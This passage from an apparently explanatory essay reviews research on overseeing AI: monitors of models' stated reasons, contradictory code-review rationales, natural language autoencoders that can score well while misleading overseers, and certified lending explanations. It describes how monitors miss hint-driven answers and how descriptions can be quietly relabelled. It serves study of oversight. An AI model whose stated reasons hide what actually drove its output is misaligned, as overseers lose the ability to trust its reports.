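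Schauer argued that a court commits itself to a rule when it gives a reason. If the same is true of the monitor, its rules contradict one another. A model can't satisfy a monitor that flags it both for ignoring a planted answer and for relying on one. Counting these alerts under a single heading like "misuse of hints" would combine alerts about opposite behaviors.

The study's false alarm figures are less reliable than its examples. Yang and colleagues multiplied the share of all responses that a monitor flagged by the share in which the model had resisted the cue. If a cue changed 20% of answers and a perfect monitor flagged exactly those, this method would give a false alarm rate of 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, even though there were no false alarms. The average false alarm figure for responses from Qwen3-14B was 54.7%, which is too high to come from this flaw alone, but the true rate could be quite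 different.

### Reasons that contradict the verdict

A monitor may give a reason that doesn't support its verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models whether short programs met their written requirements. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one, and the models could not run the programs.

Asking for an explanation changed the models' verdicts in different ways. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 59% when it also had to explain it. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2% to zero. Mistral Small became more lenient, rejecting 31% of correct programs instead of 36% and accepting 15% of faulty ones instead of 7%. An overseer therefore has to measure a monitor's error rates with the same prompt it will use in practice.

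Jin and Chen then had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported the verdict. It found 61 contradictions in its own reviews and 147 in those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, or very roughly 2% and 5% of the total. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, it rejected a program while arguing that the program was right. In 88% of Gemini's, it accepted a program while describing defects. Counting complaints instead of verdicts would therefore make GPT-4o look more lenient than it was and Gemini stricter. GPT-4o may have been too generous to its own explanations, so the difference in totals is only weak evidence that it contradicts itself less often than Gemini.

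Some reasons were wrong even though the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a program, it described the visible failure correctly in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the set of tasks, but named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71%. Part of this gap comes from how people classify bugs. One program was supposed to count digits until a number reached 0, but stopped at 12. GPT-4o pointed to this condition, and a programmer could have fixed the bug from its explanation. But it described the bug as missing logic, while the official label was a wrong value.

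An overseer can count reasons by first sorting them into common categories. Jin and Chen did this with 4,190 reasons for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 2,018 (48%) alleged an error in the program's logic, and another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Since all the programs were correct, these counts reflect the reviewers' habits, not faults in the code. An overseer who didn't know the programs were correct could easily have reported these alleged logic errors as real.

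### Reasons that someone can check

One remedy is to ask for reasons that can be tested. Jin and Chen had the reviewers write a corrected version of each program they rejected, then ran both versions. The researchers overturned the rejection if both versions passed the tests and behaved identically, since the correction was then unnecessary, or if the original passed and the correction failed. Across the five models, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 55% to 16% on one set of tasks and from 69% to 29% on another. The number of faulty programs accepted rose slightly, because the tests didn't catch every fault.

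*Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about charts. In every rationale, the model must state the chart type, reproduce the underlying data as a table, and show how the answer follows from the table. A reader can then tell whether an error came from misreading a bar or from bad arithmetic. This works because each chart has a correct table to check against. There is no such reference for a complaint that a chatbot was manipulative, so a fixed format would make alerts easier to sort but would not ensure that they are correct.

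A standard format can still help if the monitor's developer trains it on known cases. Yang and colleagues asked for reports with a category, severity, quotations and a confidence score, and trained a small model to prefer correct reports to incorrect ones. It achieved the best balance of misses and false alarms for six of the eight types of cue. But the training reports came from the same types of cue and datasets as the test, and the scores rely on the flawed multiplication. It is therefore unclear how much the model would improve monitoring elsewhere.

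### Descriptions of a model's activations

A transcript monitor can only work with what the system wrote. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method for turning the activations themselves into English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a short description of it.
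2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each activation is a list of 3,584 numbers from one layer of the network at one position in the text. If h is the activation, V(h) the description and R the reconstructor, training tries to minimise the average of

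1 − cos(R(V(h)), h)

where cos is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. Nobody has to label what an activation means, since the original activation is the target. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that training was unstable if both models began as exact copies of the model under study. The developers therefore train them first on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that precedes each activation.

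*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the reconstruction score as a way to assess how much of the original state the text retains. The score measures only how much the reconstructor can recover from the text, and the reconstructor, unlike a human overseer, learned during training how the verbaliser uses words.

### The relabelling argument

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that an overseer will learn anything true from the descriptions. An example with two words is enough to show why. Suppose a verbaliser can write only "honest" or "deceptive", and someone builds a second pair that swaps the words:

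| What the model is doing | First pair writes | Second pair writes | Both pairs rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | "honest" | "deceptive" | the truth-telling activation |
| Lying | "deceptive" | "honest" | the lying activation |

In the second pair, the reconstructor swaps the words back before rebuilding the activation, so both pairs rebuild identical activations and get the same score. An overseer who takes the words at face value would always be right with the first pair and always wrong with the second.

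The general proof replaces the swap with any one-to-one relabelling σ of texts. The new verbaliser writes σ(V(h)), and the new reconstructor undoes σ before it starts, so

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Any score that depends only on the rebuilt activations stays the same, but what an overseer learns changes, because it depends on whether the verbaliser and the overseer use words the same way.

The proof shows that a misleading pair with a high score can exist, but not that training produces one. Starting with English summaries makes a complete swap of meanings unlikely, and Denamganaï accepts that among pairs people train, better reconstruction may go with more useful descriptions. But Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a standard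 one. A judge considered only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the standard one's.

Evidence is mixed on whether a verbaliser and its reconstructor develop a private code, like the encoding that occurs in feature selection. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs consistently did so in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, and reconstruction then depended on false wording. However, a released verbaliser for Qwen passed a test in which the researchers reversed individual claims and checked the effect on reconstruction. Denamganaï gave descriptions from one released pair to the reconstructor of another. For Qwen, the outside reconstructor did at least as well as the pair's own. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the pair's own reconstructor did better on some tests, which suggests that the pair shared some conventions.

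### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï then tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. For example, a false version might replace a story about reality-shifting with one about time travel.

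The reader's score is the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one. A reader can sometimes pick out the true account without any evidence, just because it differs from the others, so Denamganaï repeated each test with evidence from an unrelated conversation. The score on the repeated test is the baseline for a normalised gain like the one in the studies of models' stated reasons.

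A language model judged the accounts using the verbaliser's descriptions. For Qwen, it scored 0.615, compared with 0.563 when the descriptions came from other conversations. This gain of 0.052 is 12% of the possible gain of 0.437. For Gemma, the judge achieved about 25% of the possible gain. When it read the transcripts instead, it achieved 92% to 100% across the two models.

The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from. When each false account was a true account of another conversation, most readers of Qwen's activations or their descriptions had gains of 58% to 74%. An overseer could therefore use the descriptions to sort conversations by topic fairly well, but should not rely on any particular detail in them.

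This comparison puts the descriptions at a disadvantage. Each covers a single activation near the end of a conversation, and one activation may not contain every detail. A simple classifier trained to recover the conversation's content directly from Qwen's activations gained only 17%, so some information was probably lost before the verbaliser wrote anything. The transcript judge also had an advantage, because Denamganaï had discarded false accounts that another model rated as convincing when given the transcript. And nobody needs a description of an activation to learn what a user asked for, since the request is in the transcript.

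### When the transcript doesn't contain the answer

Denamganaï's second experiment is closer to what overseers want from these tools. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. If a model answers B without a hint but D when the prompt says a professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor favours B and the model still answers B, the hint made no difference. In both cases, the hinted transcript shows only a hint and a matching answer, so a reader needs other evidence to tell whether the hint changed the answer.

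The activations contained evidence of whether the hint mattered. A linear probe, which multiplies an activation's numbers by learned weights and adds them up, distinguished cases where the hint mattered from cases where it didn't fairly well. Given one random case of each kind, it would rank them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the moment of answering. Some hints pointed to wrong answers more often than others, which would have helped a judge who knew the right answers. Denamganaï therefore also scored the cases where every hint was wrong. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% on any set of cases.

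Counting mentions of hints would therefore be useless here, even with known cases for calibration, because the count would be zero whether hints had caused all of the answers or none. The miss rate, m, is 100% and the false alarm rate, f, is zero, so the denominator in the formula for the real rate, 1 − m − f, is also zero.

The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact question. Denamganaï also chose the position in the text where the probe worked best for Qwen, and the verbaliser might have mentioned the hint at another position. But an overseer who trusted the descriptions would not have known to check other positions.

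### The case for the method

With a probe, auditors can test only for what they have thought to look for, while a description can alert them to something they didn't expect. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* makes this case for the method, reporting that it can reveal what a model "thinks but doesn't say" and that Anthropic uses it in safety testing before releasing models. Anthropic also reports that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves during training. The relabelling proof does not rule out this trend.

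Later tests only partly support Anthropic. Denamganaï cites an evaluation by Blank and colleagues in which models had to complete sentences such as "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is". Natural language autoencoders often revealed the unstated intermediate step, in this case iron. But nearly every description also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Anurin, whom Denamganaï also cites, found that as the reconstruction score rose during training, the descriptions' success at revealing deliberately implanted behaviours fell or fluctuated.

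An investigator can use a monitor's descriptions even if they are unreliable, as long as each claim can be checked with a separate test. If a monitor reports that a model followed a professor's hint, for example, the investigator can remove the hint and ask the model again. The same test can be used to check the reasons a model gives for its own answers.

Researchers are also trying to improve the descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes training verbalisers on preferences between descriptions to reduce false claims. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions contain knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It uses descriptions of four to eight activations per text, so the result doesn't depend on a single position.

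## What can be certified when the rationale is not fixed?

A certificate can guarantee that a lender used the same model for everyone and produced each explanation by the method it announced, even if every applicant gets a different explanation. For small models, it can also guarantee that an explanation is true of the model for inputs close to a given applicant's. Certifying that the grounds for a decision are acceptable is much harder, because someone first has to state what is acceptable in a form that a program can check.

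For applicant A, whom the lender declined for a debt ratio above 40%, a certificate might state any of these four things:

- The lender applied one fixed model to A, D and everyone else.
- The lender produced the explanation with the method and settings it had announced.
- The explanation is true of the model, so the high debt ratio really does lead it to decline A.
- The grounds are acceptable, so a lender may decline people for this reason.

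None of these four guarantees the others. A lender could apply the same model to everyone but explain it falsely, or could truthfully give a reason that the law forbids. Some scores look like certificates but cover none of the four. For example, a natural language autoencoder can get just as high a reconstruction score when every description is false.

### The lender chooses the explanation

Certificates matter most when those giving an explanation and those receiving it want different things. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast a loan refusal with the development of a skin cancer detector. The company that builds the detector and the doctors who use it both want the most informative explanation. A bank that refuses a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive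 to give one that nobody can contest.

The bank can do this without lying, because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact model, and the reference data that some methods compare the applicant with. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, so a bank could pick whichever suited it.

The choice of model also gives the bank some freedom. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so the explanations alone gave little indication of whether the model had learned anything.

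Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations, because checking whether they have anything to do with the decisions requires query access to the model, and an examiner with that access can test the decisions directly. This conclusion is slightly too strong. Truthful explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an auditor needs, as the XAudit experiments with decision trees showed, but the auditor has to know that the explanations are truthful.

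### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) responds to this criticism with a system that uses two cryptographic tools to let a lender prove how it produced an explanation while keeping its model secret.

A commitment is a short string that the lender calculates from the model's weights and publishes. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender cannot later find different weights that match it.

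A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a secret meets a stated condition without revealing the secret. Let x be A's file, w the lender's weights, and P a program that outputs 1 if the decision and explanation follow from x and w. The lender proves that it has weights w that match the commitment and for which P(x, w) = 1. An honest lender can always produce a proof that passes, and the chance that a dishonest lender can pass with a false claim is negligible. A learns nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation reveal.

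ExpProof applies these tools to LIME:

1. The lender commits to the weights and to a secret random number. It also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them.
2. A sends the lender a file and another random number.
3. The sum of the two numbers determines the random variations of A's file.
4. The lender runs the model on the variations, fits LIME's linear model, and sends A the decision, the most important features and a proof.
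5. A's software checks the proof against the published commitment.

The joint random number prevents a lender from rerunning LIME until an awkward feature drops out of the list, which it could do if it controlled the randomness.

Some steps of LIME take a lot of computation to prove, so the proof uses shortcuts. For example, the lender supplies a lower limit on the error of any linear model, and the proof shows that the error of the lender's own linear model is within a small margin of that limit. This avoids repeating the search for the best linear model.

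The proof covers the first two claims on the list. If A and D compare their proofs and find the same commitment, the same weights produced both decisions. If the lender replaced its model between B's application and D's, their commitments will differ. The system also prevents a lender from answering an auditor's queries with a different model. This only works if the lender publishes a single commitment, because otherwise it could give each applicant a different one.

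### What the proofs cost

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 variations and five listed features per explanation. For neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. An applicant could therefore check a proof on almost any device.

The lender does most of the computation. Each proof took 1.5 minutes on the 64-processor server used in the experiments, so 1,000 proofs would take 25 hours, although the researchers did not try to run the work in parallel. The networks had only two layers of 16 units. The proof software required rounding their weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1%.

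### A valid proof of an uninformative explanation

A valid proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but the explanation may still not be useful. Suppose A's debt ratio is 70%, far above the limit, and the model declines all 300 variations of the file. Because every outcome is the same, the linear model has no difference to attribute to any feature, and A learns nothing about what would have led to approval.

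The experiments might not reveal this problem because they measure quality as the share of nearby files on which the linear model and the real model agree. If the real model declines every nearby file, an explanation that amounts to "always decline" gets a perfect score.

To avoid such explanations, Yadav and colleagues also built a version called BorderLIME. It starts at the applicant's file and moves in small steps in several random directions until the decision changes. It then explains the model at the closest point where the decision changed. These explanations matched the model at least as well as standard ones, but an average proof took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17. The explanations also describe a hypothetical person on the edge of approval, and the reasons for that person's decision may differ from the reasons for A's.

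The proof doesn't make LIME stable, either. If A sent a different random number, the lender might return a different list of features with an equally valid proof. ExpProof stops the lender from changing LIME's settings for individual applicants, but the lender could still choose settings that suit it before the first application arrives. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the settings.

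### Explanations that logic guarantees

Logical methods aim at the third claim, that the explanation is true of the model. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the output. If x is the applicant's file and f the model, the set S is a sufficient reason if

f(z) = f(x) for every file z with the same values as x on S

If "a debt ratio of 45% and two years in the job" is a sufficient reason for a refusal, nothing else in the file could have changed the decision. The system would refuse every possible file with those two values, including files that would never appear in an auditor's sample, whereas an anchor with 95% precision allows exceptions.

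According to *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), the usual way to find one is to start with the whole file and try to remove one feature at a time. A verifier, a program that searches for counterexamples, checks whether any values of the removed features could change the output. If any could, the feature goes back in.

Suppose a lender gives 6 penalty points for a high debt ratio, 3 for a short job history and 3 for a missed payment, and declines anyone with 6 or more. An applicant has all three problems and 12 points. The result depends on where the procedure starts:

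| Order of removal | Lowest possible total after each attempt | Sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, job history, missed payment | 6 (remove), 3 (keep), 3 (keep) | short job history and missed payment |
| Job history, missed payment, debt ratio | 9 (remove), 6 (remove), 0 (keep) | high debt ratio |

Each reason guarantees the refusal, and neither contains anything unnecessary. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls such an explanation "minimal" and reserves "minimum" for the smallest one possible. Here, the minimum explanation is the debt ratio alone.

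So a lender can still choose among true reasons by choosing the order. A sufficient reason is also bad advice for the applicant, because someone told only about the job history and missed payment could fix both and be declined again for the debt ratio. An auditor could reduce the lender's freedom by requiring the smallest reason or prescribing the order.

### How far logical guarantees scale

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that finding the smallest sufficient reason for neural networks in general can take an exponential number of queries to a verifier, and each query is NP-hard. The problem is much easier for additive networks, which calculate a separate score for each feature and add up the scores, because the number of queries grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

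But additive networks can't represent a debt ratio that matters only for people with short job histories. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the full difficulty returns once the separate scores can depend on even a small, fixed number of features each. It disappears again if the features fall into small groups that do not interact with one another. The procedure can then calculate, for each group T, the most that its removed features could move the score toward the opposite decision. If Δ_T is that amount and F(x) is the applicant's distance from the threshold, the remaining features are a sufficient reason exactly when

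Σ Δ_T ≤ |F(x)|

The applicant with 12 penalty points is 6 above the threshold, so the lender can leave out problems worth up to 6 points. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest set that meets the condition.

Refaeli and colleagues compared this method with one-at-a-time removal on nine datasets. These are the averages for networks with small separate groups on four of them:

| Data | Features in the reason: new method | Features in the reason: one at a time | Time: new method | Time: one at a time |
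|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 31% | 66% | 4 min | 51 min |
| Home equity credit | 21% | 55% | 12 min | 50 min |
| Adult | 20% | 26% | 14 min | 18 min |
| COMPAS | 20% | 32% | 1 min | 22 min |

The order of removal also mattered on real data. On German Credit, testing features in order of the model's sensitivity to them reduced the average size of a reason from 66% of the features to 55%.

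These guarantees have a narrow scope, because the other features could vary only within a distance of 0.1 of the applicant's own values. A reason for A's refusal therefore need not apply to D, whose file may lie outside that distance. Widening the scope usually makes these already long reasons longer. Koriche and Bounia say that exact reasons are often too large to be practical, and cite psychological research in which people could handle only four or five interacting variables at once.

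Image classifiers are harder still. Boumazouza and colleagues speed up the search by calculating a safe upper limit on how much each pixel could contribute to a wrong answer. They can then remove many pixels together, as long as the total of their limits stays within the margin. They can't test each pixel alone because several pixels may each be unnecessary but matter together, like the three problems of the applicant with 12 points. If the limits are too cautious, the explanation includes unnecessary pixels, but the guarantee remains valid.

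On a small network for handwritten digits, this approach reduced the average explanation from 160 of 784 pixels to 114. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on a compact network with five convolutional layers that recognises everyday objects. On that network, the faster method removed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation, so more than half of the picture remained. The guarantee covers only changes of up to 2/255 in a pixel's colour values, which people can barely see.

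Arbitrary language models still cannot be verified from end to end, and *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) explicitly does not attempt it. The paper checks narrower claims, such as whether a circuit extracted from a model makes the same decisions as a simple reference program on a specified set of inputs. So a lender could get a logical guarantee for a small scoring model, but not for a paragraph its chatbot writes about a refused loan.

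### A new rule for each input

Another approach is to build a system that can give only certain kinds of rationale. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a rule for each input and then follows it. The rules consist of concepts, which are features people can understand, such as "round" or "yellow".

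To decide whether a picture shows a banana, the system uses one neural network to determine which concepts are relevant and another to determine whether each should be present or absent. If "yellow" should be present, "round" should be absent and "soft" is irrelevant, the rule is "banana if yellow and not round". The system then checks this rule against the concepts it found in the picture. Unlike a LIME explanation, the rule produces the output.

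However, the next picture may get a different rule. Each concept can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so ten concepts allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. Barbiero and colleagues join the rules from the training data with "or". In a task about adding two digits, this sensibly defines 17 as 9 and 8, or 8 and 9. But an input outside the training data can still get a new rule, and Barbiero and colleagues list this lack of a reliable overall account as one of the method's main limitations.

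### A rulebook that an auditor can check in advance

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) limits the system to a finite rulebook, which it learns during training. A selector uses the whole input to pick one rule, which the system then applies to the concepts. Anyone with the rulebook can read every rule before the system makes a decision.

A program can also check whether a requirement holds whichever rule the selector picks. Debot and colleagues verified that a system with a rulebook for recognising facial attributes would never label someone as having wavy hair if it had identified them as bald, because every usable rule for wavy hair included "not bald". *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends this kind of check to a system in which some concepts depend on others. The guarantee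 depends on the system identifying the concepts correctly. If it does not identify a bald person as bald, it can still label their hair as wavy.

Suppose a lender's rulebook has three rules, all of which also require that the applicant has no recent default:

1. Approve if the debt ratio is 40% or less.
2. Approve if the applicant has ten years in one job.
3. Approve if the applicant has large savings.

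The selector picks one rule for each applicant, and the lender approves those who satisfy the rule picked for them. With four yes-or-no facts, there are 16 kinds of applicant:

| Kind of applicant | Number of kinds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recent default | 8 | always declined |
| No default, meets all three conditions | 1 | always approved |
| No default, meets none of the conditions | 1 | always declined |
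| No default, meets one or two conditions | 6 | depends on the selector |

An auditor can certify the decision for ten of the 16 kinds of applicant without seeing any applications. Applicant D belongs to one of the other six. If the selector picks rule 2 for D, the lender approves D because of ten years in one job. If it picks rule 1 for another applicant with the same four facts, the lender declines them because their debt ratio is above 40%. Both explanations are true and both rules are in the rulebook, but the selector may have picked different rules because of the applicants' neighbourhoods, which no rule mentions.

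Debot and colleagues describe a more extreme rulebook, also with three rules. One approves everyone, one approves only people who have every concept, and one approves only people who have none. The selector can approve anyone by choosing the first rule. It can decline someone who has every concept by choosing the rule that requires none, and decline anyone else by choosing the rule that requires them all. The auditor can't certify a decision for any applicant, because the outcome always depends on which rule the selector chooses.

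Debot and colleagues use this example to prove that their system can, in theory, be as accurate as any neural network. They accept that the selector's choice of rule would then amount to the answer. To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the cases they approve. Training has no such reward for refusals, so the selector can decline someone with any rule that person fails. This is a serious weakness in lending, where people mostly want to know why they were refused.

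The choice of rule therefore needs its own audit. An auditor who can submit files can test this choice the same way as the encoding. If changing the neighbourhood in a file moves the applicant from rule 2 to rule 1, the neighbourhood affected the decision.

### Accuracy and the selector

Debot and colleagues compared their system with the Deep Concept Reasoner, a decision tree that used only the concepts, and a neural network without concepts. The table shows accuracy on four tasks:

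| Task | Rulebook with selector | Deep Concept Reasoner | Decision tree on concepts | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 97.3% | 90.7% | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Adding two digits, without the concepts 0 and 1 | 94.7% | 92.2% | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Three attributes of a face | 63.2% | 35.7% | 49.6% | 65.3% |
| Positive and negative reviews | 85.1% | 67.3% | 83.2% | 88.7% |

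The rulebook scored about 2 percentage points lower than the network without concepts on faces and 4 points lower on reviews. It scored higher on digits, probably because the other network had no concept labels to learn from. The Deep Concept Reasoner may look worse here than it is, since Barbiero and colleagues measured 97.4% for it on a similar digit task.

The second row shows how much the selector contributes. Without the concepts 0 and 1, a picture of a 0 and a picture of a 1 have the same concepts, so no rule can tell them apart. The decision tree's accuracy fell by 19 points, but the rulebook system lost fewer than 3. The missing information must have reached the answer through the choice of rule. Debot and colleagues present this robustness as an advantage, which it is for accuracy. For an auditor, it means the system can be accurate even when the rules leave out important evidence.

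### Can anyone certify the grounds?

The methods differ in what they certify and in what access they require:

| Method | Same model for everyone | Announced method followed | Explanation true of the model | Grounds acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | yes, with one public commitment | yes | no | no |
| Sufficient reason | no | an auditor with the model can check | yes, within a stated distance | only for specific facts that someone tests |
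| Deep Concept Reasoner | no | an auditor with the model can check | the rule produced the output | no |
| Rulebook with selector | no | an auditor with the model can check | the rule produced the output | only for requirements that hold under every rule |

A cryptographic proof helps least with establishing the grounds for a decision. Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless explanations. A lender could commit to that model, run LIME honestly on it, and give every applicant a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a proof of how the developer trained the model, a kind of proof that other researchers have studied.

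Logical methods can answer the narrower question of whether a decision depended on a particular feature. Suppose the law forbids a lender to consider sex. An auditor can use a verifier to check whether all the features except sex are a sufficient reason for refusing applicant A. If they are, changing A's recorded sex could not have changed the decision. This check takes a single query, and the lender can't exploit a choice of explanations. It doesn't rule out indirect discrimination, because the model could still rely on a feature closely correlated with sex.

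Debot and colleagues suggest that experts could prevent bias by removing unacceptable concepts from the rulebook during training. But the selector still receives the whole input, so an applicant's neighbourhood can determine which rule they get, even if experts have removed it from every rule. To prevent this, the lender would also have to remove the neighbourhood, and anything that reveals it, from the selector's input.

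A lender could also commit to its selector and prove which rule it had picked for each applicant. The cryptography seems to allow this, although the proofs would take a lot of computation for a large selector. Applicants would then know that the same selector had picked all their rules, but not why it had picked different rules for different applicants.

The lender could solve that problem by publishing how it chooses among the rules, for example by work history for employees and by savings for the self-employed. Applicants would still get different reasons, but the rulebook and the published method of choosing would together form a global rule that anyone could check. The loss of accuracy might be small if the concepts contain most of the relevant evidence. The decision tree, which has no separate selector, was only 2 points less accurate than the rulebook system on reviews, but almost 14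 points less accurate on faces.
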